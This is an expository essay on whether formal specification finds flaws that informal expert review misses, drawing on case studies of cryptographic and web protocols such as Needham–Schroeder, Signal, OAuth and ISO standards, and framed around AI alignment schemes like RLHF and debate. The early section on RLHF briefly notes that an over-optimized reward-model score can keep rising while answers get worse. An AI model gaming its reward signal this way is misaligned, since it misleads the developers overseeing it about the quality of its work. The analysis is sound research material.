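# Whether Formally Specifying Alignment Schemes Reveals Flaws That Informal Review Misses

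## What it means to specify an alignment scheme formally

An alignment scheme is a proposed procedure for training or overseeing an AI system so that it does what its developers or users intend. Researchers usually propose such schemes in prose, and other experts read them, argue about them, and accept or reject them. People who design security protocols, processors and storage systems have long been able to write a formal specification as well, which describes a design and its goals in a language with exact mathematical meaning. A program can then check whether the design meets the goals. Doing the same for alignment schemes would take real work, and whether it is worth doing depends largely on how often it would expose flaws that discussion misses.

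### Alignment schemes and their reviewers

The best-known scheme is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks into three steps. First, developers train a language model to answer users' questions. Next, they collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. The score only approximates what people want, so if developers optimize for it too hard, it can keep rising while the answers get worse. This is a failure mode, a way a scheme can break its stated goal even though every part follows the description.

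Debate is a scheme for questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. In the version proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a human judge picks a winner. Training rewards each system for winning. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

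Informal review here means experts reading and discussing a design in prose, and also includes pencil-and-paper proofs that no machine has checked. Alignment work gets this kind of review in journals, at conferences and on online forums. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed venue that began inviting papers in 2026, say that traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the field's problems, and that conference reviewers are rushed and weakly motivated. Online forums are fast, but the founders think only the most popular posts reliably get deep expert review. As founders of a new journal, they have a reason to criticize existing venues, though their complaints are specific enough to check. The Alignment Journal's scope includes counterexamples to claimed guarantees, and attempts at formalization that failed for a reason the author can state.

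In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced safety researchers scored research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and scored the proposals again. Before the discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. Afterward, they agreed 68% of the time, counting only preferences held with strong confidence. Some of the disagreement arose because one person had misread the text. These results suggest that one expert's approval of a prose proposal is a weak guide to what another expert will think. They don't measure how well experts find flaws in an alignment scheme, because the researchers were judging the quality of research plans written by an AI model.

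### The parts of a formal specification

Van Lamsweerde's *Formal Specification* defines a language as formal when it has rules for which sentences are well formed, rules for what the sentences mean, and rules for drawing further conclusions from them. The third set of rules lets software derive conclusions from a specification.

A formal specification lists the parties and the moves open to each. It also describes the environment, which is everything the design depends on but doesn't control. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of assuming that a message gets through whenever the channel hasn't failed, and also lists the crashes, disk errors and operator actions that may occur at any moment. If someone may be working against the design, the specification includes a threat model, which lists what that adversary can do. Finally,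 the specification includes properties, which are exact statements of what the design must always or never do.

Engineers distinguish safety properties, which rule out something bad (the system never loses committed data), from liveness properties, which require something good to happen eventually (every request gets a response). An invariant is a property that holds in every state the design can reach. Some important behavior fits none of these well. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai describe services that stay congested after a burst of load, even once the load has eased somewhat. They use simulation for such cases.

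The original debate proposal already specifies part of the game formally, by fixing the order of moves and making the game zero-sum. The judge is harder to formalize because its suggested instruction is an English sentence about who said the most useful true thing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) replaces the judge with a mathematically defined verifier and sets the first debater's payoff to the probability that the verifier accepts. This defines the game exactly, but the mathematics can't establish whether the verifier resembles any human judge.

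Van Lamsweerde points out that no formal specification means anything until someone explains, in ordinary language, what its terms stand for in the world. Authors can get this wrong and produce a misformalization, a formal statement that differs from what they meant. Van Lamsweerde thinks first attempts are rarely correct, though even a wrong specification often helps people find problems in the original prose.

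### A worked example: the car key fob

Paulson's *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* uses the electronic car key as the simplest example of a protocol and of what can go wrong with one. Early fobs sent a fixed secret code, and the car unlocked if the code matched its own copy.

A specification of this can be short. The parties are the fob and the car. When the owner presses the button, the fob sends the code $s$, and when the car receives $s$, it opens. The environment is a radio channel that anyone nearby can hear. The threat model allows an attacker to record any signal and transmit it later, but not to guess $s$. If $p$ is the number of times the owner has pressed the button so far and $u$ is the number of times the car has opened, the required property is that $u \le p$ always holds.

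| Step | Event | $p$ | $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner presses the button; the fob sends $s$; the attacker records it | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | The car receives $s$ and opens | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | The owner locks the car and walks away | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | The attacker transmits $s$; the car opens | 1 | 2 |

At step 4 the property fails. A sequence like this is called a counterexample trace when a tool finds it. The fob and the car both followed the design exactly. The result also depends on the choice of property. The design would have passed if the property had been "the car opens only on receiving the correct code", because the replayed code is the correct code. The mistake is not limited to early fobs. NIST's *CVE-2022-27254 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of vulnerabilities, records that the 2018 Honda Civic sends the same signal for every door-open request.

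One repair is for the fob to send the encrypted date and time, but then it needs an accurate clock. The more usual repair is a fresh random challenge, which takes three messages between the fob $F$ and the car $C$:

$$\begin{aligned} 1.\quad F \to C &: C \\ 2.\quad C \to F &: \{N\}_{K} \\ 3.\quad F \to C &: N \end{aligned}$$

The fob sends a request that identifies the car. The car generates a new random number $N$, encrypts it with a key $K$ that only the car and the fob hold, and sends it to the fob. The fob decrypts it and sends $N$ back. A recording of an old $N$ is useless because the car generates a new one for each request.

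The description leaves open whether the fob answers every challenge it receives or only one that follows a press of the button, and anyone writing it down exactly has to decide. If the fob answers every challenge, an attacker can send the first message (the car's identifier isn't secret), relay the challenge to the fob in the owner's pocket, and relay the answer back. The car then opens with $p = 0$ and $u = 1$. This attack fails if the fob gives at most one answer per press.

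### Model checking and theorem proving

Model checking automatically searches the states of a specified design for one that breaks a property. For the fob, a state consists of the position of the lock, the two counts, any challenge still waiting for an answer, and any messages the attacker holds. The program begins at the initial state, tries every move open to every party, and does the same from each new state it reaches. If it finds a state that breaks the property, it prints the sequence of moves that led there. Clarke and Wing, in their 1996 survey *Formal Methods*, regard these counterexamples as the technique's greatest strength, because they usually show subtle design errors. The weakness is that the number of states multiplies as a design grows. Checkers of that time routinely handled 100 to 200 state variables, and by storing sets of states compactly they had covered some systems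 with $10^{120}$ reachable states. The search also needs a finite model, so a check that allows three presses of the fob does not cover a fourth.

Theorem proving has no such limit. The author expresses the design and the property as formulas in a logic and derives the property from axioms by fixed rules. A proof is machine-checked when a program such as Lean, Isabelle or EasyCrypt has verified every step. For the repaired fob, let $a$ be the number of challenges the fob has answered. Each answer uses up a press, so $a \le p$. The car accepts each random number only once, and only the fob can recover it, so $u \le a$. Both inequalities hold at the start and no party can break them, so $u \le p$ holds however many times the owner presses the button. Real designs need far longer arguments. Clarke and Wing call interactive proving slow and often error-prone, but they add that the person doing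 it often learns a good deal about the system.

The fob proof assumes that nobody can guess $N$ or break the encryption, and that the chip in the fob behaves as specified. The verification boundary is the line between what has been proved and what is trusted without proof. Model checking has one as well. Engineers at Amazon often ask how they can know that the running code matches the checked design, and Newcombe and colleagues answer that they do not know that it does.

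### Three ways a flaw can surface

Sometimes the author finds the flaw while writing the specification, before running any tool. For example, the author can't finish it without answering the question about the fob and the button, but someone reading the prose can miss the question. An engineer at Amazon who specified an algorithm found no bugs but did find several important ambiguities in its documentation.

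In other cases a tool finds a counterexample trace. When an Amazon engineer checked the replication system of DynamoDB, a large database service, the model checker found a bug that could lose data. The shortest trace that exposed it had 35 steps. Extensive design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed the bug, as had the engineer's own detailed informal proofs. A reader would probably not find that particular interleaving of failures and recoveries by thinking about what might go wrong.

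The remaining possibility, that a proof step fails, is the hardest to interpret. Clarke and Wing describe a 1995 project to check the division routine of an AMD processor, starting from an informal proof of its correctness. The proof had gaps and mistakes, but the routine turned out to be correct. A year later the same theorem prover exposed bugs in the square-root routine itself. So a failed step may mean that the design is flawed, or only that the proof is.

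These require very different amounts of effort. A careful writer might catch the ambiguities without a formal language, so they are the weakest evidence for formal specification, and a 35-step trace is much stronger.

### The question as a counterfactual

The question about formal specification is how many designs already accepted by experts had flaws that formal work found and further informal review would have missed.

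A list of discovered flaws can't settle whether formal specification reveals flaws that informal review misses. It doesn't show how many designs were specified in total, since a researcher who specifies a sound design and finds nothing wrong rarely has much to publish. It also omits the flaws that formal work missed. Newcombe and colleagues are unusually candid in reporting that model checking failed to find a liveness bug in a data structure because nobody had set it to check liveness.

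Some entries on such a list shouldn't count as flaws. Paulson complains that security researchers prize new attacks, which has given people who verify protocols an incentive to report impossible ones, such as an attack that puts two random numbers into a field with room for one. Whether other entries count depends on the threat model. The most famous attack in the field, on a protocol by Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder, requires a dishonest participant, and Needham objected that their paper had never claimed to cover that case.

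The hardest part is establishing what further review would have found. In the DynamoDB case, the engineer was convinced that further conventional work would not have caught the bug. This opinion is informed, and the earlier failed reviews give it some weight, but it is still a judgment made in hindsight. In another Amazon case, a model checker took a few seconds to find a subtle bug that the team already knew about from months of testing. The bug shows what formal tools can find, but it does not count as a flaw that would have been missed without them. The team's fix is better evidence, because the team had designed and reviewed it before the checker showed that the bug could still occur by a different route.

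A better study would cover a complete set of accepted designs, including those in which formal work found no flaws, and record what review each had already received. Ideally, one group of experts would specify the designs formally, and a second group would spend the same number of hours rereading them.

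## Attacks found in single cryptographic protocols

Case reports on single protocols fall well short of that kind of study, but the good ones record who had accepted the design, what the formal model covered and how the flaw was found. These details are often enough to judge whether people would have found the flaw without formal methods. Cryptographic protocols are good cases to examine because they are short and public, and experts have been trying to break them for decades.

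### Needham–Schroeder

Needham and Schroeder published their public-key protocol in 1978. It is meant to let two users of a network, $A$ and $B$, each confirm that the other is really there. Each user has a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message to that user, and a private key, which decrypts it and which nobody else holds. The full protocol has seven messages, four of which fetch public keys from a server. Lowe, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, leaves those four out and studies the other three:

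$$\begin{aligned} 1.\quad A \to B &: \{N_A, A\}_{K_B} \\ 2.\quad B \to A &: \{N_A, N_B\}_{K_A} \\ 3.\quad A \to B &: \{N_B\}_{K_B} \end{aligned}$$

$N_A$ and $N_B$ are nonces, random numbers that each user generates for a single run. The subscript after the braces shows whose public key encrypts the message. Only $B$ can decrypt message 1, so when $N_A$ comes back, $A$ concludes that $B$ is present. $B$ likewise concludes that $A$ is present when $N_B$ comes back.

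Lowe described $A$ and $B$ as small processes and added a third for an intruder, who can read, block, replay and forge messages. The intruder is also an ordinary user with a public key, so $A$ may start a run with it. The model checker FDR confirmed that $A$ accepts a session with $B$ only if $B$ took part. It also checked whether $B$ accepts a session with $A$ only if $A$ was trying to reach $B$, and found a counterexample trace. In the table, $I$ is the intruder.

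| Step | Run between $A$ and $I$ | Run between $I$, posing as $A$, and $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $A \to I: \{N_A, A\}_{K_I}$ | |
| 2 | | $I \to B: \{N_A, A\}_{K_B}$ |
| 3 | | $B \to A: \{N_A, N_B\}_{K_A}$, which $I$ intercepts |
| 4 | $I \to A: \{N_A, N_B\}_{K_A}$ | |
| 5 | $A \to I: \{N_B\}_{K_I}$ | |
| 6 | | $I \to B: \{N_B\}_{K_B}$ |

$A$ wants to talk to $I$, the intruder. $I$ decrypts $A$'s opening message and encrypts it again for $B$, which opens a run with $B$ in $A$'s name. $I$ can't read $B$'s reply, but the reply has exactly the form that $A$ expects from $I$, so $I$ passes it on and $A$ decrypts it. At step 5 $A$ sends $N_B$ to $I$. By the end $B$ believes it has a session with $A$, who never tried to contact $B$.

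The repair adds $B$'s name to message 2, which becomes $\{N_A, N_B, B\}_{K_A}$, so at step 4 $A$ finds $B$'s name where it expects $I$'s. FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol with one initiator and one responder, each limited to one run. Lowe then proved by hand that an attack on any larger system would imply an attack on this small one.

Many people had accepted the original Needham-Schroeder protocol, which stood for 17 years. Burrows, Abadi and Needham had published a proof of it in a logic they designed for reasoning about authentication. Lowe calls that proof incorrect. Meadows explains the error more precisely in *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol*. The logic assumes that participants don't divulge secrets, but the attack needs an intruder who will pass on a secret nonce. Lowe's model added a dishonest participant who has a key. A program that checked the steps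 of the proof would presumably have accepted them, because the error was in the assumption.

This attack has six messages, and anyone who asks what happens when $A$ contacts a dishonest user can work it out on paper, but nobody seems to have asked for 17 years. Formally specifying an intruder makes the question hard to avoid, because the author has to decide whether the intruder can be a user. Lowe had reported the attack in an earlier paper, which leaves some doubt about how much the model checker contributed, though Meadows credits FDR with the discovery.

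Before seeing Lowe's version, Meadows had also specified the protocol for a different tool, which searches backward from an insecure state. That specification included the messages that fetch keys. It reproduced Lowe's attack and led to others, one of which depends on mistaking a nonce for a name. The intruder sends $A$ a reply intercepted from $B$ as if it were the first message of a new run. $A$ reads $N_B$ as the name of the party starting the run and sends the server an unencrypted request for the public key of a user called $N_B$. Meadows concedes that proper formatting usually prevents this, but thinks such attacks are useful for showing where the formatting matters.

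### A flaw found or a requirement changed

Needham was "jolly annoyed" by the attack, according to Paulson, and so were other senior researchers. Needham objected that the 1978 paper never covered dishonest participants, and its wording supports him. The paper assumes an intruder who can alter, copy, replay and forge messages anywhere on the network, but the protocol is for "principals that choose to communicate securely". The Dolev–Yao threat model, which appeared five years later and is now standard, allows the intruder to be a legitimate user as well. Paulson concludes that the protocol fails under that model but is correct by its own criteria.

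This judgment of the design seems right. But Paulson also remarks that almost nobody appears to have noticed the assumption, which matters more for the question of what review misses. Readers who thought the protocol was safe on a network with dishonest users had misread its guarantee, and 17 years of discussion hadn't corrected them. So the case is fairly good evidence that formal work catches misunderstandings about what a design is for, but poor evidence that it catches design errors.

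How much harm the attack does is also debatable. If $A$ and $B$ use the nonces to authenticate the rest of their session, as Burrows, Abadi and Needham suggested, the intruder can keep posing as $A$, though it can't read what $B$ sends. Needham and Schroeder had recommended digital signatures for this. Meadows notes that signatures stop the intruder from continuing the impersonation, but $B$ still wrongly believes that $A$ opened a session.

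### TLS 1.3

TLS encrypts most web traffic, and its working group encouraged formal analysis of version 1.3 while the drafts were still changing. In 2016 Cremers, Horvat, Scott and van der Merwe modeled the tenth draft in Tamarin, a prover for security protocols, and proved its main secrecy and authentication properties. They then added a feature proposed for the next draft, which let a server ask a client to prove its identity after the connection was open, and found that an attacker could impersonate a client when the client resumed an earlier connection.

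The pattern resembles the Needham–Schroeder attack. A client willingly connects to a malicious server, which relays messages to an honest one, and the client's signature doesn't cover enough to show which connection it belongs to. This time the threat model was clearly realistic, because web clients connect to untrustworthy servers all the time. But the working group had not yet accepted the feature, and it kept reviewing drafts for another two years. The case therefore shows that formal analysis can find a flaw early, but it is weaker evidence that informal review would have missed it.

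### Signal's key exchange

Several teams have modeled Signal's messaging protocol, each including details that others left out. The protocol has three parts. A key exchange gives two people a shared secret, the Double Ratchet derives a new key from it for every message, and Sesame manages people's devices and conversations. Signal, WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger all use the Double Ratchet. An important goal is forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals the keys on a phone today can't decrypt yesterday's messages.

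Early analyses of Signal's protocol were reassuring, including a pencil-and-paper study by Cohn-Gordon and colleagues that found no major flaws in the design. In 2023 Signal replaced its key exchange with PQXDH, which is meant to stop future quantum computers from decrypting messages recorded today. Within a month, Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues (2023) had machine-checked proofs about it, reported in *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH*. They used ProVerif, which treats encryption as unbreakable and searches for attacks on the protocol's logic, and CryptoVerif, which checks the kind of probabilistic proof that cryptographers write. One of the four authors worked at Signal.

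To start a conversation in PQXDH, the sender downloads the recipient's public keys from Signal's server. Some are for Diffie–Hellman, an established method for two people to derive a shared secret from each other's public keys. One is for a post-quantum key encapsulation mechanism (KEM). The sender uses the KEM key to produce a new secret and a ciphertext from which only the holder of the private key can recover that secret. Both people then combine all the secrets into one.

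The specification did not fully define how to encode Diffie–Hellman and KEM public keys as bytes. Bhargavan and colleagues could not complete their CryptoVerif proof until they assumed that an encoded key of one kind could never be mistaken for the other. When they kept the ambiguity in their ProVerif model, the tool found an attack. A malicious server sends a Diffie–Hellman key in place of the KEM key, the sender uses it anyway, and the resulting secret is probably guessable. The opposite swap weakens three of the four Diffie–Hellman secrets, so adding the post-quantum part could have made the older protocol less secure. Signal's own software was not vulnerable, because its two kinds of key have different lengths and each starts with a byte that identifies its type.

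They also found a subtler problem with the KEM:

1. The attacker has stolen one of the recipient's KEM private keys, but not another.
2. A sender uses the stolen key's public half, and the attacker recovers the secret from the ciphertext.
3. The attacker makes a new ciphertext that yields the same secret under the recipient's other key, and swaps it in.
4. The recipient accepts it.

One stolen key therefore compromises KEM secrets that the recipient sets up with other keys, even after the recipient deletes the stolen key. A KEM can satisfy the standard security definition and still allow this attack. Kyber, the KEM in Signal, prevents it by mixing the public key into the secret, but the alternatives HQC and BIKE tie the secret only to the ciphertext.

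Signal responded with a second version of the specification, which requires encodings that can't collide. Under this version, if the KEM doesn't bind the public key to the secret, the protocol must do so. Signal also emphasized that a sender should be able to tell a one-time key from a "last-resort" key, which the recipient keeps for longer. Bhargavan and colleagues then proved that the new version has all the properties they wanted.

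They say they found no serious issue in the design, mostly gaps in the document. A careful reader might well have asked about the encodings. The KEM problem was less likely to come up in discussion because some KEM designers tell people to rely on the standard definition alone, although cryptographers already knew of related attacks. The tools also needed supervision, because the first ProVerif model left out a field called info, and ProVerif reported several attacks that the field prevents.

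### The Double Ratchet

The 2023 model covered one message per conversation. It also left out the deletion of one-time keys, so Bhargavan and colleagues listed replay protection among the properties they had not proved. Both omissions mattered later, when *Automated formal analysis of Signal's Double Ratchet* (Cheval, Jacomme and Richards, 2026) examined the component that produces the message keys.

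The Double Ratchet changes keys in two ways. A phone derives each message key from a chain key, then immediately replaces the chain key using a one-way function, so an attacker can't use the current chain key to read earlier messages. Whenever the conversation changes direction, the phones also mix in a new Diffie–Hellman secret, which shuts out an attacker who had stolen the earlier keys. Messages can arrive late or out of order, so a phone has to store the keys of messages it has skipped. Storing these keys makes the design much harder to model, and earlier analyses left this feature out, according to the comparison by Cheval and colleagues.

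| Analysis | Ratchet steps covered | Late messages | What the attacker can steal | Recovery after a theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil-and-paper studies | any number | no | everything in the current state | proved |
| ProVerif model with the older key exchange | at most 3 | no | everything in the current state | weaker form proved |
| Model in the DY* framework | any number | no | everything in the current state | weaker form proved |
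| Tamarin model | any number | no | Diffie–Hellman keys only | not proved |
| Cheval and colleagues, ratchet alone | any number | yes | everything in the current state | proved |

ProVerif found one attack on Signal without help. Signal's specification describes its functions in Python. When a message arrives, the code compares the sender's public key in the message header with the stored key and, if they differ, derives new keys before decrypting. At the start, the recipient's stored key and chain key are both None, Python's way of representing a missing value. If an attacker sends a header whose key is None, the keys match, so the code skips the derivation and computes the message key from the chain key of None. Anyone can compute that message key, so the attacker can forge the first message.

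The tool could find this attack because the researchers had translated the specification into ProVerif almost line for line. Earlier teams had studied the ratchet only in combination with a key exchange, where the starting state is slightly different and the attack fails. A programmer reading that function slowly might have noticed the problem, but apparently none had. Cheval and colleagues found no vulnerable software, and Signal corrected the specification in November 2025.

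The other two attacks worked on Signal's real code, and credit for them is harder to assign. When someone opens a new conversation, the recipient's phone builds a temporary state containing a copy of one of its medium-term private keys. Signal later deletes that key to protect old conversations, so the copy must never reach permanent storage. But if the first message of the new conversation failed to decrypt, Signal's code tried to decrypt it using the phone's other conversations. If one of those worked, the code saved everything, including the copy. An attacker could cause this by attaching a message from an existing conversation to the opening of a new one.

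The researchers had removed a confirmation step from their model to try to simplify the proof, and ProVerif produced a trace showing what goes wrong if a phone stores an unconfirmed state. With that in mind, they read through the code several times, found a way to make it store one, and wrote a test that confirmed it. ProVerif could not have found this attack itself, because the model didn't include Sesame, the component that tries the other conversations.

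The remaining attack came from the gap that the 2023 analysis had declared. The proof for the ratchet needed every session to start from a different key, and the PQXDH model it built on couldn't guarantee this because it had no protection against replays. The researchers therefore checked how Signal's code handled replays. It rejected a second opening message that used the same public key, but on the curve Signal uses, an attacker can alter a public key so that it looks different and still gives the same shared secret. The phone then creates two sessions with the same starting keys, and someone who later steals the state of the duplicate can read messages from the original. After the warning, Signal's developers found another way to alter the key and blocked both in the same update.

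Neither attack exposes anyone's messages unless the attacker also steals keys from the phone, and each works only against some sessions. Exploiting the stored private key also requires breaking Kyber. The two flaws are still the first known weaknesses in Signal's forward secrecy, found after several pencil-and-paper and computer-aided studies of the same protocol. The earlier proofs were correct, but they covered the components separately or in a simplified combination, and these flaws were in how the components fitted together. The new proofs took ProVerif experts several person-months, and the same time spent reading the code might have exposed both flaws, but the researchers knew what to look for because a proof had needed it.

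### Audience injection in OAuth and OpenID

OAuth 2.0 lets a user give an application limited access to an account held elsewhere, and OpenID Connect builds on it to support logins such as "Login with Google". The company that holds the account runs an authorization server, which asks for the user's consent, then issues the application a token. FAPI is a stricter family of protocols for settings such as banking. A group at the University of Stuttgart has analyzed these standards for a decade with a detailed mathematical model of the web. Fett, Küsters and Schmitz (2016) found four attacks on OAuth 2.0 while trying to prove it secure, proposed repairs, and proved the repaired version secure in their model.

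FAPI's working group later invited the same institute to analyze FAPI 2.0 while it was still a draft. In *Formal Security Analysis of the OpenID FAPI 2.0*, Hosseyni, Küsters and Würtele again found several attacks, worked with the group on repairs, and proved the repaired protocol secure. Some of the attacks followed patterns that the working group already knew and had tried to avoid, which is direct evidence that specialists can miss flaws in review even when they are looking for the right kind of mistake.

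In mid-2024 the Stuttgart researchers moved on to a related standard, OpenID Federation, and found a flaw that affected many of the others too. It concerns the way an application proves its identity to an authorization server. The application signs a short statement that contains its own identifier and an "audience", which names the server that the statement is for. Many of the standards allowed or encouraged the application to use the server's token endpoint as the audience. This is the web address where applications collect tokens, and each server announces its own. Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues (2026), in *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice*, describe the attack, which goes as follows:

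1. A malicious server announces an honest server's token endpoint as its own.
2. An application registers with both servers. It uses the same signing key for both, and the malicious server gives it the same identifier that it has at the honest one. These identifiers aren't secret.
3. The application signs a statement for the malicious server. Following the announcement, it names the honest server's token endpoint as the audience.
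4. The malicious server forwards the statement to the honest server, where the signature, identifier and audience are all correct.

The attacker can now impersonate the application. A user who gives the real application access to an account at the honest server may be giving that access to the attacker. The attack also works only if the application identifies itself at some other address of the malicious server, such as the one for registering a request in advance. If the application sent its statement only to the announced token endpoint, the statement would go straight to the honest server and the attacker would never see it. Separate standards define those other addresses, which may help explain why readers of any one document didn't see the problem.

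Experts had noticed the loose wording. According to *Minutes interim-2025-oauth-04* (2025) from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, the standard that introduced these signed statements did not define their audience well, and later specifications had added clarifications. But there is no sign that anyone had recognized the attack before the Stuttgart analysis. Needham's objection doesn't apply here, because OAuth's security guidance already covered attacks by malicious authorization servers. Of the cases in this section, this one best supports the view that formal work finds what review misses, because many people had read the standards, companies had deployed them widely, and the attack worked within the accepted threat model.

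The researchers found the attack by writing the design down exactly and attempting a proof by hand, without computer assistance. The Stuttgart model they used is a formal specification of the web. Hosseyni and colleagues say that rival models are much more abstract because of the limits of the tools behind them. The University of Stuttgart's *Audience Injection* (2026) says the institute still hopes to add computer assistance.

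The same researchers had examined FAPI 2.0 without finding this attack, so lack of skill doesn't explain why they missed it. The most likely explanation is how they described the protocol. Hosseyni and colleagues describe the signed statement as containing the server's issuer identifier, a name that belongs to one server and that the application checks. The attack fails when that identifier is the audience. But according to Jones (2026), in *Progress Report on Handling an Actionable Security Vulnerability*, the editors changed FAPI 2.0 in December 2024 to make the issuer identifier the only permitted audience, which suggests that the earlier text allowed others. If so, the researchers modeled a safe reading of text that implementers could also read in an unsafe way, and their proof was sound but covered only the safe reading. The University of Stuttgart names Norway's national health platform,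 which uses FAPI 2.0, as one system that had been vulnerable. FAPI 1.0 had also been formally analyzed, and it is also on Jones's list of specifications to repair.

The application has to fix the flaw by using the issuer identifier everywhere, because the honest server can't tell that anything is wrong. The researchers reported the flaw privately on September 20, 2024. (The university dates the discovery to summer 2025, which can't be right.) The editors agreed on the solution within months and changed some specifications without saying why, while vendors updated their software. In February 2025, the OpenID Foundation disclosed the flaw in its *Notice of a Security Vulnerability*, which reported no known compromises.

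Changing the standards themselves took much longer. Jones, who edits several of them, admits that the group meant to finish quickly but was still working on the changes 20 months later. The main OAuth correction went to the IETF's publishers in May 2026, and the updated security guidance by Würtele and colleagues was still a draft in July. In April 2026 the Stuttgart group began a new analysis of OpenID Federation, using a model revised to match the final text, partly to verify that the repair works.

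## How often flaws appear when a whole standard is analysed

Researchers have also analyzed every protocol in two international standards, each containing many short protocols that a committee had already reviewed. They reported the sound protocols as well as the flawed ones, so their results indicate how common such flaws are, which single cases can't.

### ISO/IEC 9798

ISO/IEC 9798 is a standard for entity authentication, in which one party confirms that another is who it claims to be. Other standards require it, including guidelines for European banks. Its publishers had revised it several times to remove weaknesses and ambiguities, most recently in 2010. A committee that evaluates cryptography for the Japanese government then asked for a formal analysis. In *Provably Repairing the ISO/IEC 9798 Standard for Entity Authentication* (2012), Basin, Cremers and Meier analyzed all 17 protocols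 in parts 2 to 4 with Scyther, a tool that automatically searches for attacks by a Dolev–Yao intruder across any number of protocol runs.

Basin and colleagues first had to decide what the protocols were supposed to achieve, because the standard has no threat model and doesn't define authentication. Its introduction lists some relevant attacks, such as replaying a message or reflecting it back to its sender, but gives no guarantee that any protocol resists them. They therefore tested several strengths of authentication. The weakest, aliveness, requires only that the supposed partner has done something. Agreement also requires that the two parties hold the same data and the partner was playing the expected role.

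The reported attacks affect five protocols and two variants. A sixth protocol also fails, but only if software mistakes a name for a random number.

One kind of attack, the role mixup, works on protocol 9798-4-3, in which $A$ and $B$ share a key $K$ and send one message each. Without the unprotected text fields, the protocol is:

$$\begin{aligned} 1.\quad A \to B &: T_A,\ f_K(T_A, B, \mathit{Text}_1) \\ 2.\quad B \to A &: T_B,\ f_K(T_B, A, \mathit{Text}_3) \end{aligned}$$

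$T_A$ and $T_B$ are time stamps or sequence numbers. Only someone who knows $K$ can compute the check value $f_K(\ldots)$. The text fields are optional, and each application decides what to put in them. Alice and Bob are both honest in the attack:

1. Alice starts a run with Bob and sends him message 1.
2. Bob replies with message 2, whose check value covers $T_B$, Alice's name and $\mathit{Text}_3$.
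3. The attacker intercepts the reply and delivers it to Alice as the opening message of a new run.
4. An opening message from Bob would have a check value covering a time stamp, Alice's name and a text field. Bob's reply has exactly that, so Alice accepts it, answers, and finishes the run.

Alice now believes that Bob started a conversation with her, when he was only replying. She has also read $\mathit{Text}_3$ as $\mathit{Text}_1$. If an application put payment orders in $\mathit{Text}_1$ and receipts in $\mathit{Text}_3$, Alice would treat a receipt as an order.

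Basin and colleagues list 15 broken properties, counting each role in each protocol or variant separately. Ten of them need no special assumption. Of the other five, one comes from the confusion between a name and a random number. The other four affect the two protocols in part 2 that rely on a trusted third party, a server that issues keys. They arise only if that server also acts as an ordinary participant, which the standard didn't forbid but which would never happen in many real systems.

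The ten unconditional failures come from just three protocols and two variants. The three protocols are the same two-message exchange, built with encryption, with digital signatures and with check values. The failures are fairly mild. If the trusted server keeps to its own role, every protocol in the standard still guarantees aliveness, and Basin and colleagues expect no breaches where an application needs only weak authentication.

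The main repair adds a label inside every protected part of a message, identifying the protocol and the part's position. Alice would then see that Bob's reply was not an opening message. Basin and colleagues also proposed marking unused fields as empty and banning the trusted server from playing other roles. Their software generated proofs for the repaired versions of all 17 protocols, and Isabelle checked the proofs in under three hours on a laptop. ISO adopted the repairs.

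Some of these flaws were not new. Donovan, Norris and Lowe (1999), in *Analyzing a Library of Security Protocols using Casper and FDR*, had used a model checker to find weaknesses in six protocols from the same standard, and Basin and colleagues describe some of those attacks as similar to their own. Later revisions of the standard didn't fix these weaknesses, perhaps partly because the earlier study hadn't suggested a fix. So for over a decade the committee's review failed to remove flaws of a kind already in the literature, which is different from being unable to find them.

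### ISO/IEC 11770

ISO/IEC 11770 covers key management, mostly ways for two parties to set up a shared secret key. In *Improving the ISO/IEC 11770 standard for key management techniques*, Cremers and Horvat used Scyther to analyse all 33 protocols in parts 2 and 3. The standard lists the security properties of each protocol, so they could count false statements. But it has no threat model, and they had to infer one from those properties. For example, it lists forward secrecy for only some protocols, which makes sense only if an attacker may steal long-term keys.

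Seven of the 33 protocols had at least one false claim:

| Protocol | What fails | What the attack needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2-8, 2-9, 2-12, 2-13 | Assurance that the partner took part | A trusted server that also acts as a participant |
| 2-11 | Secrecy of the key | Software that mistakes a name for a key |
| 3-KT-6 | Assurance that both parties hold the same key | An unusual choice of optional fields, random values accepted as text, and users who play both roles |
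| 3-KA-11 | Assurance about who the client is; secrecy of past sessions | Nothing special |

The first four are closely related to the 9798 attacks. ISO had adapted these protocols from an earlier edition of 9798 and did not update them when it repaired the originals. It had already withdrawn an earlier version of protocol 2-12 after two researchers published attacks on it in 2004. Cremers and Horvat attacked the 2008 replacement. Another pair of researchers, also using Scyther, had meanwhile broken the repair that the first pair proposed.

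The flaw in the last row of the table is the most serious and the easiest to see. Protocol 3-KA-11 is a simplified version of a TLS mode in which only the server proves its identity. The client uses no long-term secret, so anybody can claim to be the client, yet the standard listed the protocol as authenticating both sides. Cremers and Horvat found the flaw with the tool, but they say manual inspection should have caught it.

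They also suggest why it didn't. People outside the working groups have to buy ISO standards to read them, and academics have studied them less than other security standards. Rather few experts may therefore have examined a standard described as "accepted by experts".

### Protocol libraries

Other surveys have used collections of protocols from the research literature. John Clark and Jeremy Jacob's 1997 survey of authentication protocols became a common test set for analysis tools, and Donovan and colleagues worked through it in a 1999 study. *The AVISS Security Protocol Analysis Tool* (Armando, Basin and colleagues, 2002) credits that study with attacks on 31 of the protocols. The AVISS tool found flaws in 36, made up of the same 31, one more with no previously known flaw, and four variants. The paper lists only the protocols that failed, not the total tested, so it doesn't give a failure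 rate.

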